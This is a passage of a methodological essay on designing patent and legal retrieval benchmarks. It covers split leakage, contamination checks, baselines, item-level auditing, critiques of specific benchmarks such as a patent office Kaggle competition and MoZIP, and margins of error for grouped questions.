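The overall F1 of 94.1 therefore describes performance on familiar texts much better than on unfamiliar ones. This analysis does not compare splits, and texts that resemble many others may simply be easier. The similarity measure is also crude, since it scores "good movie" and "it's still not a good movie" as 100% similar. But it needs no new annotation, and reporting only the average would hide an 11-point difference and mislead anyone with unusual documents.

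### FormBench's patent-level split

Venugopal and colleagues split FormBench by patent, with 80% of the queries for training, 10% for development and 10% for testing. They balanced the split across detailed subject categories and used a program to confirm that no patent appeared in more than one set. All queries from one patent are therefore in the same set, which rules out the sibling problem within a patent.

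The description of FormBench's split mentions no step that merges patent families. A US applicant can file a continuation, which repeats the description of an earlier patent and adds new claims. If FormBench contains both patents and both supply queries, a test patent's relative has about an 80% chance of being in the training set. A model could then have trained on a passage identical to the gold passage. The size of the problem is unknown, but each passage identifier contains the patent number, so anyone could measure it by looking up the families and rescoring the systems on test patents without a relative in training.

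Each training item includes a distractor from another patent (a hard negative), and Venugopal and colleagues describe no rule against drawing it from test patents. The gold passage for a test query may therefore have served as a wrong answer in training, which could either lower or raise the score.

Choosing between versions of a model is a further risk. The team plotted each model's test scores at several points during training and listed the best version. If they used these scores to choose which version to report, the test set influenced the result, even though the benchmark has 5,480 development queries for making that choice. They saved only four versions of each model, so any advantage is probably small.

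Most of the improvement from training on FormBench is specific to that benchmark. Training raised Qwen3-Embed's score by 0.177 on FormBench, but only by 0.009, from 0.820 to 0.829, on a set of queries about chemistry preprints. Nomic, another open embedding model, gained 0.219 on FormBench and 0.012 on the preprints. The models may have learned formulation patents as a type of document, which is a legitimate skill, or they may have learned FormBench's style of query or text shared between related patents. A split by family would help to separate these explanations.

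### Documents that are hard to separate

Patent continuations are the easiest of the hard cases to identify because official records link them to their parent applications. But a company may copy paragraphs on manufacturing methods into dozens of unrelated applications, which the records don't link, so a benchmark builder should check the text for copied passages too. Copied descriptions also create unlabelled correct passages, since a paragraph in a continuation answers the query as well as the same paragraph in its parent.

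Most contracts in a collection may come from one template. Keeping them together could put 60% of the data in one group, which is too large for the test set. The builder can instead ignore the template's fixed wording when measuring similarity and group contracts by their negotiated clauses. The benchmark then tests new deals on a known template, and the builder should document this limit. To test unfamiliar templates, the builder has to collect contracts from other sources.

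Questions can also share a template. LegalBench-RAG repeats the same question for many contracts, changing only the description of the contract. A model trained on part of such a set would be tested on familiar questions even if every test contract were new. In an experiment that Elangovan and colleagues cite, models did significantly worse on questions about medical records when all questions from one template were kept together in either the training set or the test set.

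A consolidated statute combines an act with all its later amendments. Two versions from different years may differ only in one number, such as a notice period that rose from thirty to sixty days, so all versions of an act belong in one family. An old version is a good hard negative for a question that specifies a date, provided both it and the current version are on the same side of the split. Statutes from different places may also be related. For example, several US states modelled their landlord and tenant laws on the same uniform act.

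Precedents are harder to split because judgments in both training and test data may cite the same leading case. Joining every pair of judgments that share a citation would probably put most of a country's case law in one group. The builder can instead split by citing judgment and report two scores, one for test queries whose gold passage was also gold in training and one for the rest. If a system finds 70% of the familiar passages and 30% of the new ones, and 60% of test queries have familiar passages, the overall score of 54% doesn't show how well it does on either kind of query. For a stricter test, the builder can delete every training query whose gold passage is also gold in the test set.

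The familiar passages are still worth testing, because lawyers often need leading cases and a working system would retrieve them. But a baseline that ignores the query and ranks passages by how often training judgments cite them would show how much of the score comes from popularity alone. UK-PRBENCH could use this baseline, since its description doesn't make clear whether a judgment can appear on both sides of the split.

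A shared search corpus can't be confined to the training or test side of the split. If the test is to find a passage among a million, the corpus normally includes the training documents. The benchmark's builder can at least keep test documents out of the collection that supplies training distractors. Whether a model may read the unlabelled test documents before the test depends on how the system will be used. A company can let its search system read all its files in advance, so allowing this can be realistic if every model tested has the same access.

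Venugopal and colleagues trained the Nomic model further on the raw text of FormBench's whole structured corpus, including the test passages but no queries, and its score fell from 0.147 to 0.008. After further training on the benchmark's queries, it reached 0.3665, while a model that had skipped the raw text reached 0.3668. Training on the test passages gave no advantage here, but the first stage had damaged the model so badly that the result is weak evidence about gentler methods.

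### Splitting by date

A date-based split trains on documents from before a cutoff date and tests on later ones. This imitates real use, where a search system has to handle documents written after the ones it learned from. It also prevents a kind of leakage that a random split by document allows. If a 2020 judgment is in the test set and a 2023 judgment is in the training set, the 2023 judgment may quote a paragraph from the 2020 one, including the citation that the system is supposed to find.

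| | Split by document family | Split by date |
|---|---|---|
| Near copies | On one side, if the families are complete | May be on both sides |
| Documents later than the test documents | May be in training | Never in training |
| Test documents | The same mix as the training data | Only recent ones |
| Changes in law and vocabulary | Barely affect the score | Lower the score if they matter |

The two methods measure different things, and a low score on a date-based split may have nothing to do with leakage. Kocur cites Lazaridou and colleagues' finding that language models get worse on text from after their training period, and that increasing model size alone doesn't solve this. A builder who wants to prevent leakage and test on new documents should use both methods, by setting a cutoff date and then deleting training documents from the same family as any test document.

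In patents and case law, splitting by date can make only the query new, not the gold passage. Prior art has to be older than the claim it defeats, and judges cite earlier cases, so a query from 2026 may have a gold passage that is decades old and was also the gold passage for many training queries.

Recorded dates can also be wrong. Kocur wanted only texts published by 1918 and started from the dates in library catalogues, but the name "Hitler" appeared in 331 documents. Thirteen scans of modern editions could not be identified from the date field. A library may also file a translation under the date of the original work. In FormBench, Venugopal and colleagues give the grant years as 1995 to 2022, but one of their published examples, patent 12,215,272, must be later, because the US patent office only reached number 12,000,000 in 2024.

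The builder also has to choose which date to use. The US patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after its first filing date, often long before it grants the patent. A patent granted in 2026 may therefore contain text that has been public since 2023.

### What no split can prevent

A split controls only which of the benchmark's data a model is trained on. Contamination happens earlier, when pretraining data includes test documents or answers. An embedding model that was never trained on the benchmark, or a commercial language model, may have been pretrained on every patent in the test set, however the benchmark is split.

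Training text does the most harm when it links a query to its gold passage. US office actions are public, so the examiner's letter about the power cord may be in a model's training data. Benchmark designers can mask a citation in a judgment, but the unmasked original is usually online. If a model has memorized the answers to 10% of items and finds the gold passage for 60% of the rest, it scores 64%, four points more than an equally skilled model that has memorized none.

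Exposure can also bias a model without giving it the answer. Tong and colleagues gave three small language models extra training on sentences about 50 pairs of invented people. The models then had to choose between two people whose biographies were in the prompt. Both biographies named the same institution, so it didn't help distinguish them. Yet the models favoured the wrong person more when the training sentences had linked that person with the institution more often than the right one. The effect grew with the imbalance in all three models, though it was slight in one. A model might similarly prefer a famous precedent to a lesser-known case that fits the query better.

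#### Closed-book tests

In a closed-book test, the model gets the query without the passages. Kochergin and Konovalov tested Qwen3-4B this way and found that memory could explain very little of its score. For a candidate list, a builder can give the model the claim, the cited patent's number and the five paragraph numbers, but none of the paragraphs' text. A score well above the 20% expected from guessing suggests that the model remembers the citation or that the paragraph numbers are a clue. Comparing scores on old office actions with scores on ones written after the model's training can separate these explanations, since the paragraph numbers would help with both and memory only with the old ones.

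A closed-book test is most useful for dividing the items into those the model can answer without the documents and those it can't, and reporting a score for each group. It doesn't prove whether the data are contaminated. A model may answer correctly from general knowledge, just as an experienced lawyer can often name the leading case from a paragraph that states its rule. A model that answers incorrectly may still recognise a passage from its training data that it couldn't recall unaided.

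#### New documents and altered facts

The most direct protection is to use documents dated after the model's training, which is why Srikumar and colleagues chose their court opinions. Models released in 2026 may well have been trained on those opinions, so the builder has to keep collecting new documents and record the date of each item. New documents can also repeat old text, so the containment test is useful here too. Since a model's training data are rarely public, the builder can instead compare new documents with older ones of the same kind, such as earlier patents in the same family.

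For older documents, a builder can test whether a model is relying on memory by changing the facts in a passage. In the bottle example, the builder could swap the decisive details, so that the hospital monitor's LED responds to an empty flask and the sports bottle's light responds to time without a drink. The sports bottle then becomes the gold passage. A model that still picks the hospital monitor may be recalling the examiner's citation, or it may have misread the passages, so the builder should compare its accuracy on altered items with its accuracy on similar items that it can't have seen. An expert needs to check these edits, because the rest of the patent may contradict the new text.

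#### Private test sets

Keeping the queries and labels private stops them from entering future training data through the benchmark, but the underlying office actions or judgments remain public. Confidential contracts and internal reports offer better protection, if their owners allow the builder to use them. Testing a commercial model through an online service also sends the queries to its provider, so the builder needs an agreement that the provider won't keep them or train on them.

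Outsiders can't inspect the labels of a private set, which makes errors like those described in earlier sections harder to find. One compromise is to publish a sample of items with their labels and keep the rest private, after checking that the two parts give similar scores. The published sample should come from different document families than the private items, or it will reveal part of the private test.

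## Testing whether the score reflects retrieval skill

A benchmark can have sound labels and a clean split and still reward something other than finding the right passage. The gold passage may be easy to pick out without the query, or a few faulty items may determine which system ranks first. Builders can catch most of these problems by running a few simple baselines before release and checking the results item by item.

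### Baselines that should do badly

These results should worry the builder of a five-candidate test, where chance is 20%:

| Check | Worrying result | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 ranks the candidates | Close to the best model | Shared words are enough to find most gold passages |
| BM25 ranks the candidates | Well below 20% | Keyword search supplied the distractors, so choosing the passage least like the query beats guessing |
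| A model sees the candidates but not the query | Well above 20% | Something in the gold passages gives them away |
| A model sees each item in several orders | Accuracy depends on the gold passage's position | The model favours some positions |
| Practising experts take the test | They often reject the gold passage | The label is wrong, or the item lacks information they need |

*Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) hid the questions of general multiple-choice benchmarks and showed language models only the answer options. In 11 of 12 cases, the models did significantly better than they would have by always giving the most common answer. The highest score was 58.5%, on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. HellaSwag was also the only dataset in which people had written the correct answers and a model had written the wrong ones, so testing with the options alone matters most for benchmarks with model-written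 distractors.

A model can also infer the missing question from the options. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined the written reasoning of models that saw only the options. On school science questions, the models had guessed the original question in 83% of the cases they answered correctly, but in only 9% of those they got wrong. Inferring the question takes real reasoning, but a retrieval benchmark that allows it is flawed, because a system should need the query to identify the gold passage.

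When distractors are made by altering the gold passage, a model can easily identify the gold passage without the query. Suppose the gold clause lets the supplier terminate on sixty days' written notice, and each of four distractors changes a different detail: the party, the action, the period or the form of notice. Four of the five candidates then agree with the gold clause on every detail, so a model can find it by choosing the most common version of each. A safer list has four candidates, one for each combination of "supplier" or "customer" with "thirty" or "sixty" days. Each value then occurs twice, so the model needs the query to choose between them.

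For tasks that ask for a decision about the query, the builder should instead test a model with the passages hidden. Knappich and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict whether a claim is new over an earlier patent, but gave it only the claim. It was right 75.2% of the time on a test set in which half the claims were new. The best language model that also read the earlier patent reached 70.7%. The classifier had probably learned the wording that applicants add when they narrow a claim, such as "wherein". The team had already removed two other clues by matching the lengths of the two groups of claims and deleting the reference numerals, which averaged 12.1 per granted claim and 0.3 per original claim.

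Their language models had no training on the task and did not seem to use this shortcut. On 278 claims chosen because the classifier got them wrong, the largest model's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 65.1%. But the problem also appears in PANORAMA's novelty task, where a model that saw only the claims beat most of the language models that Lim and colleagues had tested. A high score after training on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a system compares the claim with the earlier patent.

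To test the effect of order, a builder can show each item five times, with the gold passage in a different position each time. Suppose a model picks the gold passage wherever it appears for half the items and picks the first candidate for the rest. Its average accuracy is 60%, but it gets only 50% of the items right in all five orders. Long prompts may be too expensive to repeat. Luo and colleagues instead gave each source document a random position and kept it the same for every model, which makes the comparison fair but doesn't show how much position matters.

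### Experts under the same conditions

Without an expert score, nobody can tell whether a model's 60% is poor or close to the best possible. Lim and colleagues say they do not yet know how hard their tasks are for practitioners or how well the scores predict success in real examination. Knappich and colleagues also leave open how well a team of experts would do and how often its members would agree.

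Like the models, the experts should have no search tools, and they should see the same candidates and surrounding text. They should work in the field of the query, because a specialist in telecoms patents may do badly on chemistry. People who helped to choose the items can't provide the baseline, since the builder may have dropped the ones they got wrong. If three experts each spend ten minutes on every one of 100 items, the work takes 50 hours and costs $25,000 at the $500 an hour assumed earlier. An expert accuracy of 80% on 100 independent items has a margin of error of about eight points.

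The pattern of the experts' answers is as useful as their average score. If all three experts choose the same distractor, the label is probably wrong. If they choose three different passages, the item is ambiguous or leaves out something they need. A second round with their normal tools can distinguish these two explanations, because the tools should supply any missing information. An expert average of 70% may reflect difficult items, faulty labels or an unnatural format, so it is not necessarily a ceiling for models.

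### Reading the results item by item

An item that every system passes, or every system fails, doesn't help to rank them. The remaining items are useful if better systems are more likely to pass them. A builder can measure this with the correlation between passing an item and the score on all the other items. Here are three invented items and six systems:

| Score on the other items | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% | Correlation |
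|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | Right | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 0.83 |
| Item 2 | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0.10 |
| Item 3 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right | Right | −0.88 |

Half the systems pass item 2 and half pass item 3, so the pass rate doesn't distinguish the two items. Item 2 is almost useless for measuring ability, and item 3 probably has the wrong label.

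Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) show in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* that if the total score fully sums up a system's ability, every question must correlate positively with that score. They used a related measure, a question's average correlation with the others, to pick 50 suspicious questions from each of nine benchmarks. Reviewers confirmed flaws in up to 84% of each benchmark's 50. Some faults were in the scoring program, which in one case accepted "$7" but not "$7.00". A candidate-list test can have the same fault if the program expects the letter B and the model gives the paragraph number.

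Retrieval benchmarks can easily violate the assumption that all items measure a single ability. If most items reward shared words, BM25 gets a high total score and the embedding models get low ones. An item whose gold passage uses different words from the query will then correlate negatively with the total score, because the embedding models pass it and BM25 fails. Deleting it would remove the kind of item that a patent search benchmark needs. The builder can avoid this by calculating the correlations separately for keyword systems, embedding models and language models.

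Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, describes each item with a curve instead of a single correlation:

P = c + (d − c)/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

P is the chance that a system of ability θ passes the item, b is the item's difficulty, and the parameter a sets how sharply the chance changes with ability. Very weak systems pass with probability c and very strong ones with probability d. For a sound item with five candidates, c is about 0.2 and d is about 1, so a system whose ability equals the difficulty passes about 60% of the time. If the label is wrong, strong systems select the same other passage, so d is close to zero.

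In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) fitted this curve to the results of 114 models on seven benchmarks. They fitted each item once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, then ranked the items by how much better the second curve matched the results. Among the top 200 items, 95% of those with a clear answer had wrong labels. GPT-5.4 judged the labels using verdicts from several strong models, so its judgments may share errors with the models whose results produced the ranking.

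They also tried smaller groups of models. The table gives the share of the 100 most suspicious items that had wrong labels, for their method and for a simple count of how many of the ten strongest models rejected the label:

| Models | Curve fitting | Count among the ten strongest |
|---|---|---|
| 114 | 98% | 89% |
| 57 | 97% | 88% |
| 29 | 90% | 86% |
| 15 | 85% | 85% |
| 7 (all counted) | 71% | 75% |

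Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, but few builders of specialist benchmarks will manage that. A builder with fifteen systems or fewer might as well use simple counts.

A good hard negative can produce the same pattern as a wrong label. Weak systems guess among the candidates, while stronger ones capture enough of the bottle claim's meaning to wrongly select the sports-bottle passage. Land and Bikel acknowledge that results alone can't separate the two cases, so an expert has to read every suspicious item before the builder changes it. Wrong labels can also help test for leakage. On items with suspected wrong labels, one model's answers matched the label 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models, which could mean that the model had learned the labels.

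Builders should also count how often systems choose each distractor. If systems never choose two of the four, the item is in effect a choice among three options, and the chance level is 33%.

### The case against two patent benchmarks

Chikkamath and colleagues support their criticism of patent benchmarks with two cases. One is a competition that the US patent office ran on Kaggle, a data science site. Each task gave a patent and its 50 nearest neighbours, meaning the patents that an embedding model had rated most similar. Competitors had to write a keyword query of at most 50 tokens, with operators such as AND and OR, that returned the same 50 patents. The aim was to turn an AI model's results into a search that a patent professional could read. The top six teams scored from about 95 to 99.89 out of 100. (The paper gives the sixth team's score as both 95.90 and 94.90.)

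The leading teams evaded the query length limit. The official program counted tokens by splitting the query at spaces, so nine terms joined by AND counted as 17 tokens. When hyphens replaced the spaces and operators, the same query counted as one token.

The patent office had also published the neighbours of about 13 million patents, so competitors could write queries to fit known answers. They looked for combinations of words that occur in only one patent. For example, a short query with "lumos", "lysc" and a subject code returned a single patent, in which "lumos" appears once. A team could join about 25 such queries with OR and get about 25 correct results and no wrong ones.

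The scoring rewarded short, clean lists. One team reported that 25 correct results mixed with 25 wrong ones scored 50%, while 25 correct results alone scored 84%. Chikkamath and colleagues ask how such queries could reach 99% when the rules said that the organisers would fill up short lists with wrong results. A likely answer is that the score averaged the precision at every cutoff from 1 to 50. For n correct results followed by filler, that gives:

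Score = [n + n/(n + 1) + n/(n + 2) + … + n/50]/50

This formula gives 84% for 25 correct results, 95% for 36 and 99% for 45. It would also explain a discrepancy in the reproduction of the sixth team's method, which scored only 72.7%. About 36 of the 50 results were correct, which gives roughly 73% under the usual definition of average precision but 95% under this formula.

Chikkamath and colleagues got far worse results when they extracted keywords from the query patent alone, without exploiting its neighbours. Their best score over 50 results was 12.2% in Whoosh, the search software used in the competition. They also ran the sixth team's queries in Solr, another search engine, where the score fell to 15.0%. They conclude that the winning queries depend heavily on Whoosh, but much of this drop appears to come from a set-up error. In every Solr test, recall stops rising after ten results,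 as it would if Solr had returned only its default of ten. Precision in the first ten results still fell, but by much less, from 99.9% to 81.4%.

Their other objection is that one embedding model defined the correct answers. The top 50 results from GTE-large, a different embedding model, contained at most 31.5% of the official neighbours. Some of the other patents it returned may have been equally relevant, but the benchmark counts them all as wrong. This objection is decisive against using the data to compare prior art search systems. It has less force against the original competition, because the task there was to explain one model's results, so that model's neighbours were the right target. The competition did fail at its own aim, but that was because an examiner learns nothing about the results from "lumos".

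The second case is MoZIP, a multilingual benchmark on intellectual property that Ni and colleagues released in 2024. Two of its three parts, 2,000 quiz questions and 100 frequently asked questions, test legal knowledge and involve no search. The third, PatentMatch, asks a model to choose the most similar patent from a short list. Ni and colleagues selected the candidates with BM25, a proprietary embedding model and official subject classes. Chikkamath and colleagues call this circular, because a model can score well by reproducing the assumptions of the selection tools. They also object that Ni and colleagues did not run those tools as baselines, gave few details of how people graded the answers, and did not always specify which parts of a patent they used.

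These objections are based on MoZIP's design, not on an experiment. Running BM25 and the embedding model on PatentMatch would show how much the circularity affects the scores. Chikkamath and colleagues accept that MoZIP is a useful test of language understanding in the field, so they object mainly to treating it as a test of patent search.

### Whether a narrow task isolates a skill

One argument for such benchmarks is that a narrow task isolates one skill. Patent examination combines searching, reading and legal judgment, and an overall score wouldn't show which of them failed. The argument is good for narrow tasks in general, but it depends on two things that a benchmark builder can test.

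A benchmark score reflects retrieval skill only if the task requires that skill. The Kaggle competition did not meet this condition, because the winning teams did not need to write a readable query. A candidate-list test meets it if BM25 and a model that isn't shown the query both score near chance while experts do well.

The skill also has to matter for the larger job if the builder claims it does. Knappich and colleagues have some evidence on this. They had a 30-billion-parameter model find the relevant paragraphs of a patent and then decide whether the claim was new, and it was right 61.5% of the time. When they gave it the paragraphs the examiner had cited, it was right 61.6% of the time. Better passages did not help this model decide, so a passage-finding score would not have predicted its decisions.

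In another test, a larger model examined each feature of the claim separately. Its score for identifying the new features rose from 44.7 to 59.7, but its accuracy on whole claims fell from 69.1% to 63.3%. Narrow tasks can therefore separate skills that an overall score would combine. These results are also a reason not to describe a gain on one narrow task as progress in patent examination.

### Crossing retrieval models with answering models

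When a system answers a legal question wrongly, it may have retrieved the wrong passages or misread the right ones. *Legal RAG Bench* (Butler and Butler, 2026) separates these causes by testing every combination of three embedding models and two language models. The corpus is 4,876 passages from a guide to criminal law in Victoria, Australia. Butler and Butler wrote 100 questions by hand, each with a gold passage and a full answer, and tried to make each question share as few words as possible with its gold passage.

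GPT-5.2 judged whether each answer was correct and whether it was grounded, meaning that the retrieved passages supported it:

| Embedding model | Gold passage retrieved | Correct, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Correct, GPT-5.2 | Grounded, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grounded, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kanon 2 Embedder | 86% | 95% | 93% | 95% | 97% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 52% | 77% | 76% | 96% | 87% |
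| Gemini Embedding 001 | 53% | 75% | 73% | 92% | 82% |

Replacing OpenAI's embedding model with Kanon raised correctness by 17.5 points on average. Replacing GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it by only 1.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.50). The crossed design also shows whether the effect of one choice depends on the other, which a test with only one embedding model would have missed. There was no sign of this for correctness (p = 0.96), but there was for grounding (p = 0.017). GPT-5.2 was 9 to 10 points less grounded than Gemini with the two weaker embedding models and 2 points more grounded with Kanon.

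Butler and Butler then assign each failure to a cause. They count an ungrounded answer as a hallucination, even if it is correct. A grounded but wrong answer is a retrieval error if the gold passage was missing and a reasoning error if it was present. Checking for grounding first misclassifies some failures, since a model may invent an answer because retrieval failed. It would help to run each language model twice more, once with only the gold passage and once with no passages. The first run would show how well it reasons when retrieval succeeds, and the second how often it can answer without any passages.

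The retrieval scores are probably too low. With OpenAI's embedding model, Gemini gave 77 correct and 96 grounded answers out of 100, so at least 73 answers were both. The retrieved passages included the gold passage for only 52 questions. So for at least 21 questions, Gemini gave a correct answer that other passages supported. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026) describes the same problem in Canadian case law, where many cases may be relevant to a question and a few can be enough for a sound answer. Butler and Butler allow for this by not counting a correct, grounded answer as a retrieval failure.

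They conclude that the embedding model matters more than the language model, but this depends on their choice of two leading language models of similar ability and three embedding models that differed widely. Including a small, weak language model would have made the choice of language model look more important. They disclose a conflict of interest, having founded Isaacus, the company that makes Kanon and sponsored the benchmark. The data and code are public, so others can repeat the experiment, preferably with BM25, which the original experiment did not include.

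### From a short list to open search

The PatEx-Gym framework in *Novel or Not?* tests the whole search. An AI agent gets a patent application and about a million patents and 52,000 scientific papers. It can search by keywords, BM25 or an embedding model, but sees only titles, abstracts and basic details until it opens a document. It then writes an examiner's letter. For 1,000 US applications, the test records how many of the examiner's references the agent found in its search results, how many it opened and how many it cited:

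| Agent | Correct decisions | References found | Opened | Cited | Cited as share of found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.0% | 48.7% | 35.6% | 32.4% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79.9% | 44.1% | 26.8% | 24.7% | 56% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 87.6% | 35.5% | 21.8% | 19.5% | 55% |
| PatEx-Agent-4B | 82.9% | 38.7% | 23.2% | 18.2% | 47% |
| Qwen3.5-4B (PatEx-Agent before training) | 69.7% | 23.2% | 12.1% | 12.0% | 52% |

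Claude Opus 5 was the best of the 13 general models at finding references, but it still failed to find more than half of them. The share it cited was another 16 points lower than the share it found. A candidate-list test already includes the right document, so it doesn't test the finding step, where most of the loss occurs.

Searching and choosing also improve separately. After training, the share of references that the small Qwen model found rose by 67%, but the share it cited rose by only 52%. The last column shows that the model cited a smaller share of what it found than it did before training. This contradicts the interpretation in *Novel or Not?* that the model became better at turning search results into citations.

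The decision scores are hard to interpret. Qwen3.6-27B made the most correct decisions but cited fewer than a fifth of the examiner's references. US examiners reject most applications in their first letter, so always predicting rejection might score nearly as well, but the main results do not include that baseline. As is usual with recall, an agent gets no credit for finding an equally good patent that the examiner did not cite.

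Within the top 100 results, a single query to PatEmbed-Large, a patent-specific embedding model, found 46.0% of the cited patents, compared with 45.7% for the best agent, Claude Opus 5, and 23.9% for BM25. The agents had a weaker, general embedding model among their tools. Replacing it with PatEmbed-Large raised the share of references the untrained Qwen agent found only from 23.2% to 24.6%, and the share it cited fell slightly. A retriever's score on a corpus therefore does not reliably predict how much the retriever will help an agent.

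No published test has run the same models on both short lists and open search, so we don't know whether short-list scores predict open-search performance. In PANORAMA's document task, a model chooses from eight patents, and the best untrained model scored 77.3. That score can't be compared with the 32.4% above because the models, applications and scoring all differ. A direct test would take the 1,000 PatEx-Gym applications, make a short list for each from the cited references and the top search results, and run the same 13 models on those lists. If the models ranked in nearly the same order on both tests, the cheaper short-list test could replace open search when choosing a model. Until someone runs that comparison, a short-list score is mainly evidence of how well a model compares passages.

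*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compared 27 language models on 15 benchmarks with and without answer options. Multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to performance as long as the models did all their reasoning before they saw the options. Builders of candidate lists could similarly have the model write down what the passage must disclose before it sees any candidates.

### Margins of error when questions share a document

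Results on questions about the same document are correlated. A model that misreads a contract's definitions may get several questions about it wrong, so ten questions on one contract provide less information than ten questions on ten contracts. The intra-document correlation, ρ, measures how similar the results on one document are. At an overall accuracy of 75% and a ρ of 0.2, a model that gets one question right has an 80% chance of getting another question on the same document right, compared with 60% if it gets the first one wrong.

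The MUDDLE benchmark has 270 questions on 85 documents. If the questions were independent, the standard error at 75% accuracy would be √(0.75 × 0.25/270), or 2.6 percentage points. To allow for shared documents, the variance has to be multiplied by the design effect. If every document has m questions, each question is correlated with m − 1 others, and the design effect is:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

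The average m is 270/85, or 3.18, so the design effect is 1 + 2.18 × 0.2, or about 1.44. Multiplying the standard error by the square root of this raises it from 2.6 to 3.2 points.

MUDDLE's documents actually have between 1 and 17 questions each, which makes the error larger. A document with 16 questions has 120 correlated pairs, while four documents with four questions each have only 24 in total. For unequal groups, m in the formula becomes the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the number of questions. Suppose 40 documents have one question, 25 have three, 15 have five and 5 have sixteen. That is still 270 questions on 85 documents, but m is now 1,920/270, or 7.1.

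| Assumption | Design effect | Standard error | 95% margin | Equivalent number of independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent questions | 1 | 2.6 points | ±5.2 points | 270 |
| Equal groups | 1.44 | 3.2 points | ±6.2 points | About 190 |
| The unequal groups above | 2.22 | 3.9 points | ±7.7 points | About 120 |

The value of 0.2 is an assumption. A builder can estimate ρ from the results, or avoid the formula by resampling. To resample, the builder draws 85 documents at random with replacement, keeps all the questions on each, calculates the accuracy, and repeats the process a few thousand times. The standard deviation of these accuracies estimates the standard error. For a new benchmark, adding questions on new documents reduces the error more than adding the same number of questions on existing documents.

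Comparisons between two systems should use the difference on each question, because many of the same questions are hard for both systems. Suppose System A alone is right on 30 of the 270 questions and System B alone on 16. System A leads by 5.2 points, with a standard error of 2.5 if the questions are independent, which is significant at the 5% level. If the differences have a design effect of 1.44, the standard error is 3.0 and the lead is no longer significant. Butler and Butler make this kind of correction but group the results by question, because each question appears in six combinations of models.

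### What a benchmark report should disclose

Chikkamath and colleagues ask authors to publish their prompts, code, model versions, test dates, baselines and any known exposure of the models to the data. A retrieval benchmark needs some further details:

- The report should say who decided that each gold passage was correct, what they could see when they decided, and how many items each filter removed. It should also include the full table of expert verdicts, with the disagreements.
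- Each distractor needs a record of the tool that selected or wrote it. For a corpus, readers need the number of passages, the date of the copy and the rule for including documents.
- The split needs a stated unit, such as the patent family, and a measurement of the overlap that remains.
- Every main score should appear beside the scores for chance, BM25 and experts on the same measure. Candidate-list tests also need the score without the query and the results for different candidate orders.
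- Authors should report how many answers the scoring program could not read, and whether those answers counted as wrong.
- The number of documents belongs beside the number of questions, with margins of error that allow for the grouping.
- The results of every system on every item should be public, including which passage it chose. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) shows why with questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam for language models, where some models that did well overall did worse on certain items. Average scores hide such items. If the test set is private, the authors can release the results under item numbers without the text.
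- Corrections to labels should produce a new version number, with old systems rescored where possible.
- Anyone who built or paid for the benchmark and also sells a system in the comparison should say so next to the results.
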